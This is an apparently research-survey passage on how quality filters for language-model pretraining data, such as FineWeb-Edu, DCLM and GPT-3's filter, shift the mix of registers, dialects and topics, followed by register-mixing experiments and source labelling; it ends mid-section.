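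Because fastText is simple, researchers can trace how much each word adds to a score. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) reports that most words that raise a fastText quality score are typical of the instruction data used to train chat assistants. Other corpus builders have adopted DCLM's classifier. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines it with a second classifier, trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model rated as highly educational.

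Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu with a written scoring guide instead of a reference corpus. Penedo and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, a chat model from Meta, to give each of 460,000 FineWeb pages up to five points for its usefulness in teaching schoolchildren. A page earns one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertising. It earns a second if it addresses education more directly, even if superficially or confusingly. It earns a third if it is coherent and introduces ideas from the school curriculum. A page with four points resembles a textbook chapter, and a page with five is outstanding teaching material.

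Running Llama on all of FineWeb would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a small model to imitate Llama's scores and kept the pages that scored at least 3. Judged against Llama's scores on test pages, the small model reached 82% on a measure that counts both missed pages and false alarms. Developers still use the resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on it.

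The scoring guide does not mention accuracy or sources. An encyclopedia entry on magnesium could easily earn three points, and so could a supplement seller's page that clearly explains what magnesium does in the body. The forum thread would probably get one or two, even though the pharmacist is right about the trials.

### Why common registers score low

Filters that compare pages with a reference corpus have a less obvious bias. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that the best possible classifier of this kind gives a page $x$ the score

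$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability of the page in the reference corpus and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ is its probability on the web. A high score therefore requires a page to be typical of the reference corpus and also untypical of the web.

Suppose conversational advice makes up 10% of the reference corpus and 20% of the web, while worked exercises make up 1% of the reference corpus and 0.1% of the web. If the classifier's only input is which kind a page belongs to, a page of advice scores 10/(10 + 20), or 0.33, and an exercise scores 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. The exercise scores higher even though the reference corpus contains ten times as much advice. A register that is common on the web is therefore at a disadvantage even when the filter's builders included it among their good examples.

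Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed that these filters do not simply find more text like the reference corpus. They trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly narrow selections of web pages. As the selections narrowed, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose, but the models usually got better at predicting the reference corpus at first and then got worse. For some reference corpora, models trained on the narrowest selections predicted the corpus less well than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

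The researchers also tested whether a high score means cleaner text. If it does, training on high-scoring pages might also help a model predict low-scoring ones. This mostly worked when the researchers made bad text by scrambling the words of some documents, but not when they sorted pages with a quality classifier. They conclude that the classifier's "quality" is closer to similarity in style or domain, so the filter largely selects some kinds of text over others.

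### How a filter changes the mix

If pages of kind $r$ have share $p_r$ of a corpus before filtering and the filter keeps a fraction $k_r$ of them, their share afterwards is

$$q_r=\frac{p_r k_r}{\sum_j p_j k_j}.$$

Here is an invented pool of 1,000 pages.

| Kind of page | Pages before | Kept | Pages after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 500 | 4% | 20 | 50% | 23% |
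| Commercial | 300 | 2% | 6 | 30% | 7% |
| Informational | 200 | 30% | 60 | 20% | 70% |

The filter keeps 86 pages, or 8.6%, which is close to the share of FineWeb that FineWeb-Edu keeps. Informational pages make up a fifth of the pool but more than two thirds of the pages kept. The mix depends only on the ratios between the keep rates, so a filter that kept twice as many pages of every kind would produce the same shares.

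Shares can understate the loss, since forums still supply almost a quarter of the remaining pages even though the filter removed 96% of forum pages. The 20 forum pages that survive are also a poor sample of the original 500, because they are the ones that most resemble a lesson or an encyclopedia entry. A model trained on them would get hardly any examples of forum users chatting, complaining or disagreeing.

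The keep rates in this example are made up, but real filters also shift the mix. The WebOrganizer paper, which sorted web pages by topic and format, found that quality filters implicitly set a mix of domains. Penedo and colleagues compared the topics of 50,000 pages each from FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. The educational filter had raised the share of education, history and politics and lowered the share of business, entertainment, travel and real estate.

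### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

The best-known study of whose writing a quality filter favours is *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022), which examines GPT-3's filter. OpenAI had not released the filter, so the researchers rebuilt it from the published description. Their copy distinguished reference text from random web pages with 91.7% accuracy. They then applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suited the study because they are similar publications from very different places, and the researchers could look up each school's surroundings in census data.

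Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas got higher scores, but each factor had a modest effect. With the other factors held constant, the average score was one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. Together, the factors explained 14% of the variation between schools. Some of the rest may be due to students' choice of topic, which had much larger effects.

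The researchers measured these effects in 10,000 opinion pieces. Compared with an article about food, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher, and one about sports scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added nine points. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points after allowing for topic and length. In Biber's studies, pronouns are typical of conversation and rare in academic prose, so this is direct evidence that the filter penalised a feature of register.

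Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with other ideas of quality. They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that a media-rating site considers factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets it considers unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. Articles from an unreliable outlet can therefore pass the filter if they are written in the style of a newspaper.

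The filter's scores also correlated only weakly with examiners' marks on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored well, while essays on whether to travel in a group, which tend to draw on personal experience, scored lower. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction and novels.

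These results come from a copy of a 2020 filter. The researchers could not test how the filter affected GPT-3 itself, and school newspapers are an unusual kind of text. Corpus builders have since moved to filters like those of DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, so the figures for particular schools are out of date. The problem with factuality may well persist, because neither of the newer filters uses examples or instructions that separate true pages from false ones.

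### People who describe themselves online

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the question to a much larger group of writers. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where people or organisations describe themselves, and took one other random page from each site. They ran ten filters on these pages. Five compare a page with a reference corpus, one is a set of simple rules from Google DeepMind, and four identify English.

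The researchers calculated what each filter would keep if it kept only its top-scoring tenth of pages. A filter whose scores didn't depend on topic would keep about 10% of the pages on every topic. The copy of GPT-3's filter kept 27% of pages from news and media sites, and a filter based on pages popular on Reddit kept 32%. A filter based on Wikipedia kept 26% of pages from research and university sites, but it put 22% of pages from cleaning and similar services in its lowest-scoring tenth.

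Occupations followed the same pattern. The copy of GPT-3's filter put 38% of correspondents' pages in its top tenth and 33% of home inspectors' pages in its bottom tenth. A filter based on pages that Wikipedia cites put 25% of quilters' pages in its bottom tenth. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on average.

Lucy and colleagues found that quality filters generally favoured individuals' pages over organisations', although they had expected the opposite because organisations can pay editors. DeepMind's rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', and nearly all the filters still favoured individuals when the researchers compared sites on the same topic. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, and they contained more symbols. Many of the pages in the most heavily filtered groups were lists of products and specifications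 that had probably relied on pictures. So these filters do not always disadvantage personal writing, and may remove a shop's page more readily than a blogger's page on the same topic.

Removal rates also varied with the author's location. One language identifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, partly because it misclassified names of people and products as another language and partly because some pages were in two languages.

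### African American Language

African American Language is a variety of English that many African Americans speak, and it has its own grammatical rules. For example, "he be driving" means he drives habitually. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to look for African American Language in 12 open corpora. The share of documents identified as such ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in RedPajama v2, which is only lightly filtered. In FineWeb-Edu, which they included as a baseline because of its narrow focus, the share was 0.0009%, or 15,907 of 1.8 billion documents.

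Even these shares may be too high. The classifier was trained on tweets, and three native speakers who checked 1,054 of the C4 texts it labeled as African American Language often disagreed with the label. They found features of African American Language in 45% of the texts with the lowest confidence scores, but in only 23% of those with the highest. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The classifier may also have missed documents, so the true shares are unknown.

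The native speakers thought that 51% of the C4 texts that did contain such features were probably not by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to come from a human, but some were corporate social media posts that imitated the dialect, such as one telling readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". Song lyrics were also common. At least 12% of the documents that the classifier found in C4 shared a run of eight or more tokens with hip hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues note that a model gets no explicit signal during pretraining that such a text is a lyric. Lyrics and corporate imitations could easily be learned as examples of everyday speech.

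The researchers then tested 16 automatic filters on documents from RedPajama v2. Thirteen gave lower scores to African American Language than to White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans and common on Wikipedia. Document length could explain part of this gap. The African American Language documents were about a third shorter on average, and Gururangan et al. and Lucy et al. both found that longer texts tend to score higher.

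Register could explain another part. Eleven of the 16 filters scored transcribed conversations in African American Language higher than tweets or lyrics in the same dialect. If the dialect appears online mostly in lyrics and social media posts, a filter that removes those registers will also remove most of the dialect, even if it doesn't penalize the dialect's grammar.

### Separating register from social group

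Among the studies of authors and dialects, Gururangan and colleagues compare places, Lucy and colleagues compare topics, occupations and regions, and Deas and colleagues compare dialects. Their results show that filters treat social groups differently. Because none of these studies sorts pages by register, the results don't show how much of the difference comes from the registers those groups write in.

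Penedo and colleagues published figures that help to separate the two. They trained models of the same size on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu and measured each model's perplexity on other texts. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting the next token is, on average, as hard as guessing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Test text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
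|---|---|---|
| Scientific preprints | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia articles on nutrition | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| Wikipedia articles on sport and recreation | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

Educational filtering raised the model's perplexity by a factor of 1.95 on tweets in white-aligned English and 2.33 on tweets in African American English. The two factors would be about equal if the filter had only made the model worse at predicting tweets in general. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from the tweet register, with a smaller additional increase for African American English. This is a rough estimate, because the two groups of tweets may also differ in topic.

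The table also shows that "forum" is too broad a label. Stack Exchange became slightly easier to predict and Reddit became clearly harder, though people ask and answer questions on both. Stack Exchange answers are usually explanations, while much of Reddit is conversation.

Research that sorts the pages themselves by register is recent. *Register Always Matters* (2025), which trained small models on web text from single registers, is by its own account the first study to connect register research with the selection of pretraining data. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) describes a corpus in which each text gets both FineWeb-Edu's educational score and a format label, such as news article or creative writing. With both labels, anyone can count how many texts in each format fall below a given score before removing any.

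### Filters against harmful text

Some filters aim to remove obscene or hateful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested seven filters on samples of Common Crawl from August 2024. They used a database derived from Wikidata to identify people named in each sample, and counted how many mentions of them each filter removed. Their "post-colonial" groups include people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions removed by four of the filters.

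| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of obscene words, used for C4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Toxicity classifier, used for Dolma | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The filters for harmful text removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. One reason is pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. The quality filters removed far more text overall, and they removed mentions of men at a higher rate than mentions of women. These figures describe the people a text mentions, who are usually not its authors, and include only people well known enough to be in Wikidata.

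Corpus builders cannot rely on quality filters to remove abuse, because two such filters kept sentences that another filter had flagged as harmful at a higher rate than sentences overall. The Wikipedia-based filter kept about 90% of the flagged sentences and 85% of all sentences, while the Reddit-based filter kept 69% of the flagged sentences and 55% of all sentences. Some of the flagged sentences may be harmless, since the most frequent matches for one of the word lists include "slave" and "married to", which are common in history and biography.

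### The case for filtering

Quality filters have spread because models trained on filtered text do better on benchmarks. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each of FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. With the educational filter, accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. After 38 billion tokens, the FineWeb-Edu model matched the MMLU score of a model trained on 300 billion tokens of Matrix, the next best open corpus.

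More detailed scoring can also help. In *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rate documents on 14 criteria, including accuracy, coherence and originality, and trained a small model to imitate the ratings. They also designed their sampling to keep a range of sources and subject areas. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on their top-rated documents beat one trained on 50% more data drawn without regard to quality.

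Nait Saada and colleagues attribute much of filters' value to removing bad text. Raw web data contains many keyword lists, broken pages and long product listings that few people would miss. The researchers advise against using a filter to select a tiny "golden" subset, because small collections of excellent text lack diversity.

The benchmark gains are real, but the tests suit the kind of text that the filters select. MMLU and ARC consist of exam questions, and FineWeb-Edu's scoring guide gives high scores to pages that would help a pupil answer them. Nait Saada and colleagues got their highest ARC-Easy scores when they used ARC-Easy itself as the reference corpus. Penedo and colleagues chose FineWeb-Edu's cutoff score of 3 as a compromise between results on knowledge tests and results on benchmarks such as HellaSwag, which is about everyday situations. They acknowledge that academic benchmarks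 may not reflect how people use language models.

### Do the removed registers contain reliable knowledge?

Some forum posts clearly contain knowledge worth learning. DCLM used popular explanations from a Reddit forum as examples of good text, and the results for Stack Exchange suggest that an educational filter keeps much of this kind of writing. First-hand reports are more likely to be removed. Someone who writes "I took these tablets and they upset my stomach" uses the pronouns that lowered scores in the school newspapers, and a page of such remarks teaches nothing on a school curriculum. One report is weak evidence about a side effect, but hundreds of independent ones can be valuable, and few of them would appear in an encyclopedia.

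The effect of losing commercial and trade pages is harder to judge. Home inspectors know a lot about damp walls that Wikipedia does not cover, but their websites may either explain how to recognise damp or only list prices and a phone number. Lucy and colleagues did not measure which is more common. In either case, the loss would hardly affect scores on exam-style benchmarks.

None of these teams checked the facts on the pages that filters removed. The closest evidence is Gururangan and colleagues' comparison of news outlets, which covers only one register and an old filter. Peng and colleagues included accuracy in their criteria, but GPT-4 judged it by reading the document. It could catch a wrong date for a famous battle that way, but would have little chance of catching a seller's invented account of a customer's two good weeks.

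## How does the register of training text affect a model?

Quality filters change the mix of registers in a corpus, but this matters only if models learn different things from different registers. The most direct test is to train the same model several times, each time on one register, as Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues at the University of Turku did in *Register Always Matters*.

### One model for each register

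The researchers used English web text from HPLT's second release, in which a classifier had labelled each document by register using the CORE scheme. They chose a version with near-copies removed but little other cleaning, because cleaning rules may remove more of some registers than of others. They drew 100 billion tokens from each of the nine main registers, or everything available if there was less. They did the same for two subregisters (news reports and descriptions of a thing or person) and one hybrid (pages labelled as both instructions and informational description). They trained a new 1.71-billion-parameter model on each set. For comparison, they trained one model on a random sample of all the HPLT text and another on FineWeb.

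Every model was then tested on nine multiple-choice benchmarks with no worked examples. These were MMLU, HellaSwag, two versions of ARC, PIQA (handling physical objects), SIQA (social situations), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. Random guessing would score about 31% on average.

The paper shows results for single benchmarks only in charts, but the MMLU scores follow from two averages in its appendix. One average, $a$, gives the nine benchmarks equal weight. The other, $b$, counts each of MMLU's 57 subjects as a separate test, which makes 65 tests in all. The totals $65b$ and $9a$ therefore differ by 56 times the MMLU score:

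$$\text{MMLU}=\frac{65b-9a}{56}.$$

| Training text | Average of nine benchmarks (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of instructions and information | 46.5 | 29.1 |
| All HPLT text | 45.7 | 30.7 |
| Description of a thing or person | 45.2 | 31.0 |
| Opinion | 44.7 | 29.8 |
| How-to or instructions | 44.7 | 27.0 |
| Narrative | 44.1 | 27.4 |
| Informational description | 43.7 | 31.7 |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1 | 27.7 |
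| Spoken | 42.2 | 28.5 |
| News report | 41.8 | 28.6 |
| Informational persuasion | 39.3 | 25.8 |
| Machine-translated | 37.4 | 26.6 |
| Lyrical | 35.8 | 25.8 |

Much of the ranking is as expected, with advertisements, machine translation and song lyrics at the bottom. Two results surprised the researchers. Opinion, which includes reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, did as well as instructions. News, which many people would consider good training text, scored 2.4 points lower than narrative, the main register it belongs to.

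Only the hybrid beat the unfiltered corpus, and only by 0.7 points, even though it had just 70 billion tokens and the model saw some of the text twice. The researchers trained one model per set, so it is unknown how much scores would vary between repeated runs. The order of opinion and instructions is therefore not meaningful, but the gap of nearly four points between news and the full corpus is less likely to be due to chance.

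### What each register helps with

Large differences between benchmarks are not visible in the averages. The model trained on instructions beat almost all the others on PIQA and HellaSwag but was among the worst on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. PIQA tests knowledge of how to do things with physical objects, which is what instructions are about. HellaSwag's questions come partly from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles, so the test shares a register with the training text.

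The model trained on informational description scored highest on MMLU and the harder ARC questions, but was mediocre or worse on most other benchmarks. The narrative model did well on WinoGrande and on SIQA's social questions, but scored barely above chance on the harder ARC questions. Its SIQA result is weak evidence, because SIQA scores hardly moved during training and even this model gained only about three points. The opinion model did well on SIQA, WinoGrande and CommonsenseQA.

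The ranking therefore depends on how one weights the benchmarks. Myntti and colleagues gave them equal weight so that MMLU would not dominate. If each MMLU subject counted separately, informational description would rise from sixth to first among the 12 register models and beat the model trained on FineWeb. News would rise from ninth to fifth, and instructions would fall from fourth to ninth.

### Combining registers

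The researchers next mixed the registers that had done well, in equal shares and again with 100 billion tokens per model.

| Equal shares of | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| Hybrid, instructions, description | 46.6 |
| The same plus opinion | 47.5 |
| The same plus opinion and narrative | 47.2 |
| The same plus opinion, narrative and discussion | 46.4 |
| The same plus opinion, narrative, discussion and spoken | 46.5 |

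The two best mixes beat FineWeb's score of 46.6 by 0.9 and 0.7 points. This is a good result for a simple method, since FineWeb compared dozens of filtering rules to reach its score. Adding opinion text raised the average by nearly a point, with a clear gain on CommonsenseQA.

It is less clear that discussion does harm. Adding a sixth register to an equal mix cuts each of the other five from a fifth of the mix to a sixth, so the score may have dropped because there was less opinion and instruction. The researchers allow for both explanations. The gain over the full HPLT corpus also has more than one possible explanation. None of the five mixes has a share for advertisements, machine translation or lyrics, but a random sample of the corpus contains plenty of the first two. A model trained on all the other registers in their natural proportions would show how much of the gain comes from balancing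 registers and how much from leaving out the worst text.

Repetition could explain some of the low scores for small registers. The model trained on spoken text went through its 32 billion tokens about three times, and the model trained on lyrics went through its 20 billion about five times. But earlier research found that up to four passes do little harm, and the lyrics model was already doing badly during its first pass. The researchers also point out that no benchmark tested poetry. Benchmark questions may also have leaked onto the web, mostly into certain registers, which would inflate those registers' scores.

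The larger limitation is that none of the benchmarks tests whether a model can choose between conflicting sources, judge how sure it should be, or resist a popular falsehood. A model trained on opinion blogs could become better at everyday reasoning and also more inclined to repeat bloggers' confident claims, true or not, but its score would reflect only the improvement in reasoning.

### News in Norwegian

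An experiment in Norway seems to contradict the weak result for news. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model without publishers' copyrighted books and newspapers, then continued training copies of it for 10,000 steps, each on a different selection of the copyrighted text. Newspapers raised the total score over nine skills by 6.4% and nonfiction books by 3.2%, while fiction lowered it by 1.4%. The table shows six of the skills.

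| Skill | Base model | Newspapers | Nonfiction | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 58.2 | 52.5 | 41.2 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 52.9 | 38.9 | 37.3 |
| Sentiment analysis | 69.5 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 74.2 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 41.6 | 41.1 | 39.7 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 39.9 | 37.8 | 40.7 | 41.4 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 48.0 | 56.5 | 48.0 |

The gains from newspapers are mostly in Norwegian language and translation. The language tests cover comma placement, grammar correction and idioms, which carefully edited prose should help with. Newspapers brought no real gain in world knowledge or commonsense reasoning, the skills closest to the Turku benchmarks. The two studies therefore disagree much less than their averages suggest. Their training also differed, since the Norwegian model had already learned from a broad corpus before news was added, while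 the Turku model learned only from news.

Some of the Norwegian gains may come from extra training alone, because no comparison model was trained for 10,000 more steps on the original corpus. Comparing the kinds of added text with each other is safer, but the fiction collection was little more than half the size of the newspaper collection, so training repeated the fiction text more often.

The last row of the table shows one of the few measurements related to truthfulness. Nonfiction raised the score by 3.0 points, while newspapers and fiction each lowered it by about 5.5. But the score combines a test of common misconceptions with a test of social bias, so the newspaper model may have become more biased rather than less truthful.

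There is also some evidence from Québec French. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) reports continued training of nine language models on 30 million tokens of either formal or informal text. Grammar scores hardly changed. On questions about Québec expressions, however, models trained on formal text scored 5.3 points higher on average than those trained on informal text. Informal text lowered eight of the nine models' scores on these questions but raised all nine models' scores on expressions from standard French. A developer who tested only standard French would have wrongly concluded that informal text had improved the models' Québec French.

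### Setting the mix by topic and format

Equal shares are a crude way to mix registers. In *Organize the Web* (2025), Wettig, Lo and colleagues looked for better proportions using WebOrganizer, which labels each page with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. Format covers a page's style, purpose and origin, so it is close to register, although the categories differ from those in CORE. For example, WebOrganizer puts recipes under "tutorial".

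Some of the definitions depend partly on how trustworthy the source is. A "knowledge article" has a neutral style and comes from a moderated platform or a reputable source. An organisation's "about" page can look similar, but the guidelines warn that nobody has verified it and that it may contain self-promotion. In the magnesium example, the encyclopedia entry would be a knowledge article, the forum thread a comment section and the advertisement a product page.

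The researchers labeled sample pages by giving each page's URL and text to Llama 3.1 405B, a large chat model, and asking it to pick a category. They then trained a classifier with 140 million parameters to imitate its answers and used it to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens. Topic and format were almost independent, with an overlap of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also grouped pages automatically by the similarity of their content. These groups had an overlap of 0.46 with topic but only 0.13 with format, so a developer who relies on automatic grouping will mostly miss register.

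The next step was to find a good mix. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models, with 50 million parameters each, on random mixes of formats. From the results they fitted a function $f$ that takes a mix and predicts how poorly a small model will predict the correct answers to benchmark questions. A search program then looked for the mix $\pi$ that minimises

$$f(\pi)+\gamma\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{\pi_i},$$

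where $p_i$ is the original share of format $i$ and $\pi_i$ its new share. The second term penalises mixes that are far from the original, and $\gamma$, set to 0.002, keeps the penalty small. No format could grow to more than 6.5 times its original share, so that the corpus would not run out of pages. The researchers repeated the procedure for topics and multiplied the two results. If tutorials should make up 20% of the corpus and health pages 7%, for example, health tutorials get 1.4%.

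The table shows the percentage share of some formats in the original corpus, in the mixes chosen for MMLU, HellaSwag or both, and in the text that two quality filters keep.

| Format | Original | MMLU | HellaSwag | Both | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 26.4 | 31.5 | 19.7 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product page | 11.5 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
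| News article | 9.0 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment section | 8.3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Knowledge article | 3.6 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Tutorial | 3.6 | 5.3 | 20.2 | 20.3 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 16.8 | 1.9 | 16.9 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| User review | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

These mixes agree with the Turku results on two points. The procedure greatly raised the share of tutorials for HellaSwag, and it cut news in all three mixes. The cut in news makes the weak result for English news more credible, at least on benchmarks of this kind. The mix for both benchmarks has almost no user reviews but still plenty of personal blogs, so blogs may explain more of the strong result for opinion than reviews do, though neither team trained models on blogs and reviews separately.

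Academic writing should make up 16.8% of the corpus for MMLU but 1.9% for HellaSwag, so a corpus can only be good for particular tasks.

The researchers then trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters, each on 29 billion tokens, and tested them on nine benchmarks. "Optimised mix" means the mix of topics and formats chosen for both MMLU and HellaSwag.

| Quality filter | Average without optimised mix (%) | Average with optimised mix (%) |
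|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 54.2 | 56.2 |
| DCLM | 55.1 | 56.1 |

A good mix without a quality filter did slightly better than the FineWeb-Edu filter alone, and combining a mix with a filter did best. Optimising only the formats gave a score of 53.4, and optimising only the topics gave 53.7. The researchers optimised the mix for two benchmarks, but even without a filter, it also raised the average on the other seven by 3.2 points. The FineWeb-Edu filter alone lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5 to 56.0, but with the optimised mix the score was 62.5.

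### How much of a filter's benefit comes from the mix

A quality filter changes the mix of formats and picks certain pages within each format. To separate the two effects, Wettig and colleagues copied each filter's mix of topics and formats but chose the pages within each group at random. This kept 84% of the average gain from FineWeb-Edu's filter but only 35% of the gain from DCLM's. FineWeb-Edu therefore seems to work mainly by favouring certain kinds of pages, such as knowledge articles, whose share it quadruples. DCLM's filter depends more on which pages it picks within each kind.

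A developer who wants most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit can set the register mix directly and choose how much to keep of the registers that filters remove, such as forum text, instead of filtering with a scoring guide about school lessons. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu's mix also predicted ordinary web text better than the one trained on the filter's own selection. On held-out pages from the unfiltered corpus, their perplexities were 12.9 and 14.7, compared with 12.1 for the model trained on unfiltered text.

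The paper warns that the predicted mixes rest on relatively few runs of small models and are sensitive to noise, and that it is not known how well they carry over to larger models.

### What recent open models do

*Olmo 3* divided its web pages by WebOrganizer's topics but did not use its formats. To set the mix, it trained many 30-million-parameter models on different proportions and used the results to predict performance on each benchmark task separately. It then searched for the best mix that would not repeat any group of text more than about four to seven times.

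In the research behind this method, Chen, Murray and colleagues (*Olmix*, 2026) found that mixes rank in nearly the same order when tested on models with 15 million parameters or more as on a model with one billion. Rankings from models with one million parameters were much less reliable. In a test with 64 groups of text, the best mix improved results by about 12% over the natural proportions and matched their final performance in a third of the training steps. The groups were based on source and topic, so the test did not measure what formats would add.

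One possible reason to leave out formats is the number of small models the method needs. Chen and colleagues use $3(m+1)$ models for $m$ groups, which is 75 for 24 topics but 1,731 for all 576 combinations of topic and format. Optimising topics and formats separately, as WebOrganizer's developers did, would need only 150.

The Olmo team used document type to protect privacy in its collection of academic PDFs. A conference paper and a bank statement may both contain a person's name and employer, but only the paper is meant for the public. The team therefore had a language model identify each document's type before deciding whether to remove it. A filter that looks only for names could not have distinguished the two.

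### Selecting by register and telling the model the register

In all these experiments, labels determined which pages a model saw and how often, but the model never saw the labels. If $q_r$ is the share of register $r$ in the corpus, training without labels teaches the model to predict text $x$ from the mixture

$$P(x)=\sum_r q_r\,P(x\mid r).$$

Selecting by register changes the shares $q_r$. If a developer doubles the share of forum threads, the model trains on more forum language and assigns it a higher probability. But it still has to infer from the wording whether a claim about magnesium comes from a forum, an encyclopedia or a shop. Putting a register label before each page lets the model learn $P(x\mid r)$ directly, without changing the shares. A developer could then keep news and advertisements in the corpus and mark them with the format labels that WebOrganizer already produces.

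## Does labelling documents by source improve pretraining?

Adding a source label to each document during pretraining, which researchers call metadata conditioning, usually improves small models' benchmark scores slightly. The gain depends on the kind of label and on how researchers test the model, and one team could not reproduce the best-known result. The label usually goes in front of the text, so in the magnesium thread, the forum's address would come before the posts.

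### What the model learns to predict

Suppose a document consists of the tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and has the label $c$. Metadata conditioning trains the model to maximise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t},c),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before $x_t$. This is the ordinary pretraining objective, except that every prediction can also draw on the label. The model does not have to predict the label itself. The training program leaves the label's tokens out of the loss, the penalty for poor predictions.

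If a developer leaves those tokens in, the model learns the joint probability of label and text, which has an extra term:

$$\log p(c,x)=\log p(c)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t},c).$$

The extra term rewards the model for knowing how common each source is. Developers can also put the label after the text and keep it in the loss. The same joint probability then splits differently:

$$\log p(x,c)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})+\log p(c\mid x).$$

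Now the model gets no help with the text, but at the end it has to work out where the text came from.

Chatbot users do not put a web address before their questions, so a model trained with such labels must also work without them. Developers can leave the label off some documents throughout training, or train only on unlabelled text at the end.

Labelling documents by source became known through CTRL, a 2019 language model by Keskar and colleagues. Its training documents began with "control codes", such as the web domain a text came from, and users could start a prompt with a code to choose the kind of text they wanted. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) place *Steerable by Design* in the same line of work, but they condition a three-billion-parameter model on features learned by another network instead of on sources.

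### Early tests with a handful of sources

CTRL's codes were meant to control the generated text, while *Source Prompt* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether source tags also improve a model's performance on tasks. The researchers put a short tag such as "News" before each training text. One of their corpora was 200 gigabytes of Chinese financial text from company announcements, analysts' reports, stock forums and news sites. After pretraining, they fine-tuned each model on examples from the benchmarks, with or without tags.

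T5, an older language model, averaged 71.8 on eight financial tests without tags and 74.7 with tags only in pretraining. The average reached 76.0 when the model also predicted a suitable tag for each test example. But giving the test examples random tags yielded 75.9, so choosing the right tag made little difference.

Xu and colleagues also swapped the tag names consistently, so that all news was tagged as comments, for example. BERT, another older model, averaged 67.4 with the correct names, 67.6 with swapped names and 66.2 with meaningless letters, against 62.4 without tags. They conclude that the tags work by showing which texts belong together, and that their wording hardly matters.

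These averages depend heavily on single tests. About four of the five points BERT gained came from one test, in which the model must find the subject of an event. The researchers also trained OpenLLaMA-3b, a more modern model, on general Chinese text. Tags raised its average on six tests from 68.6 to 70.5, but the whole gain came from a news classification test, and the other five scores combined fell very slightly.

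### Web domains as labels

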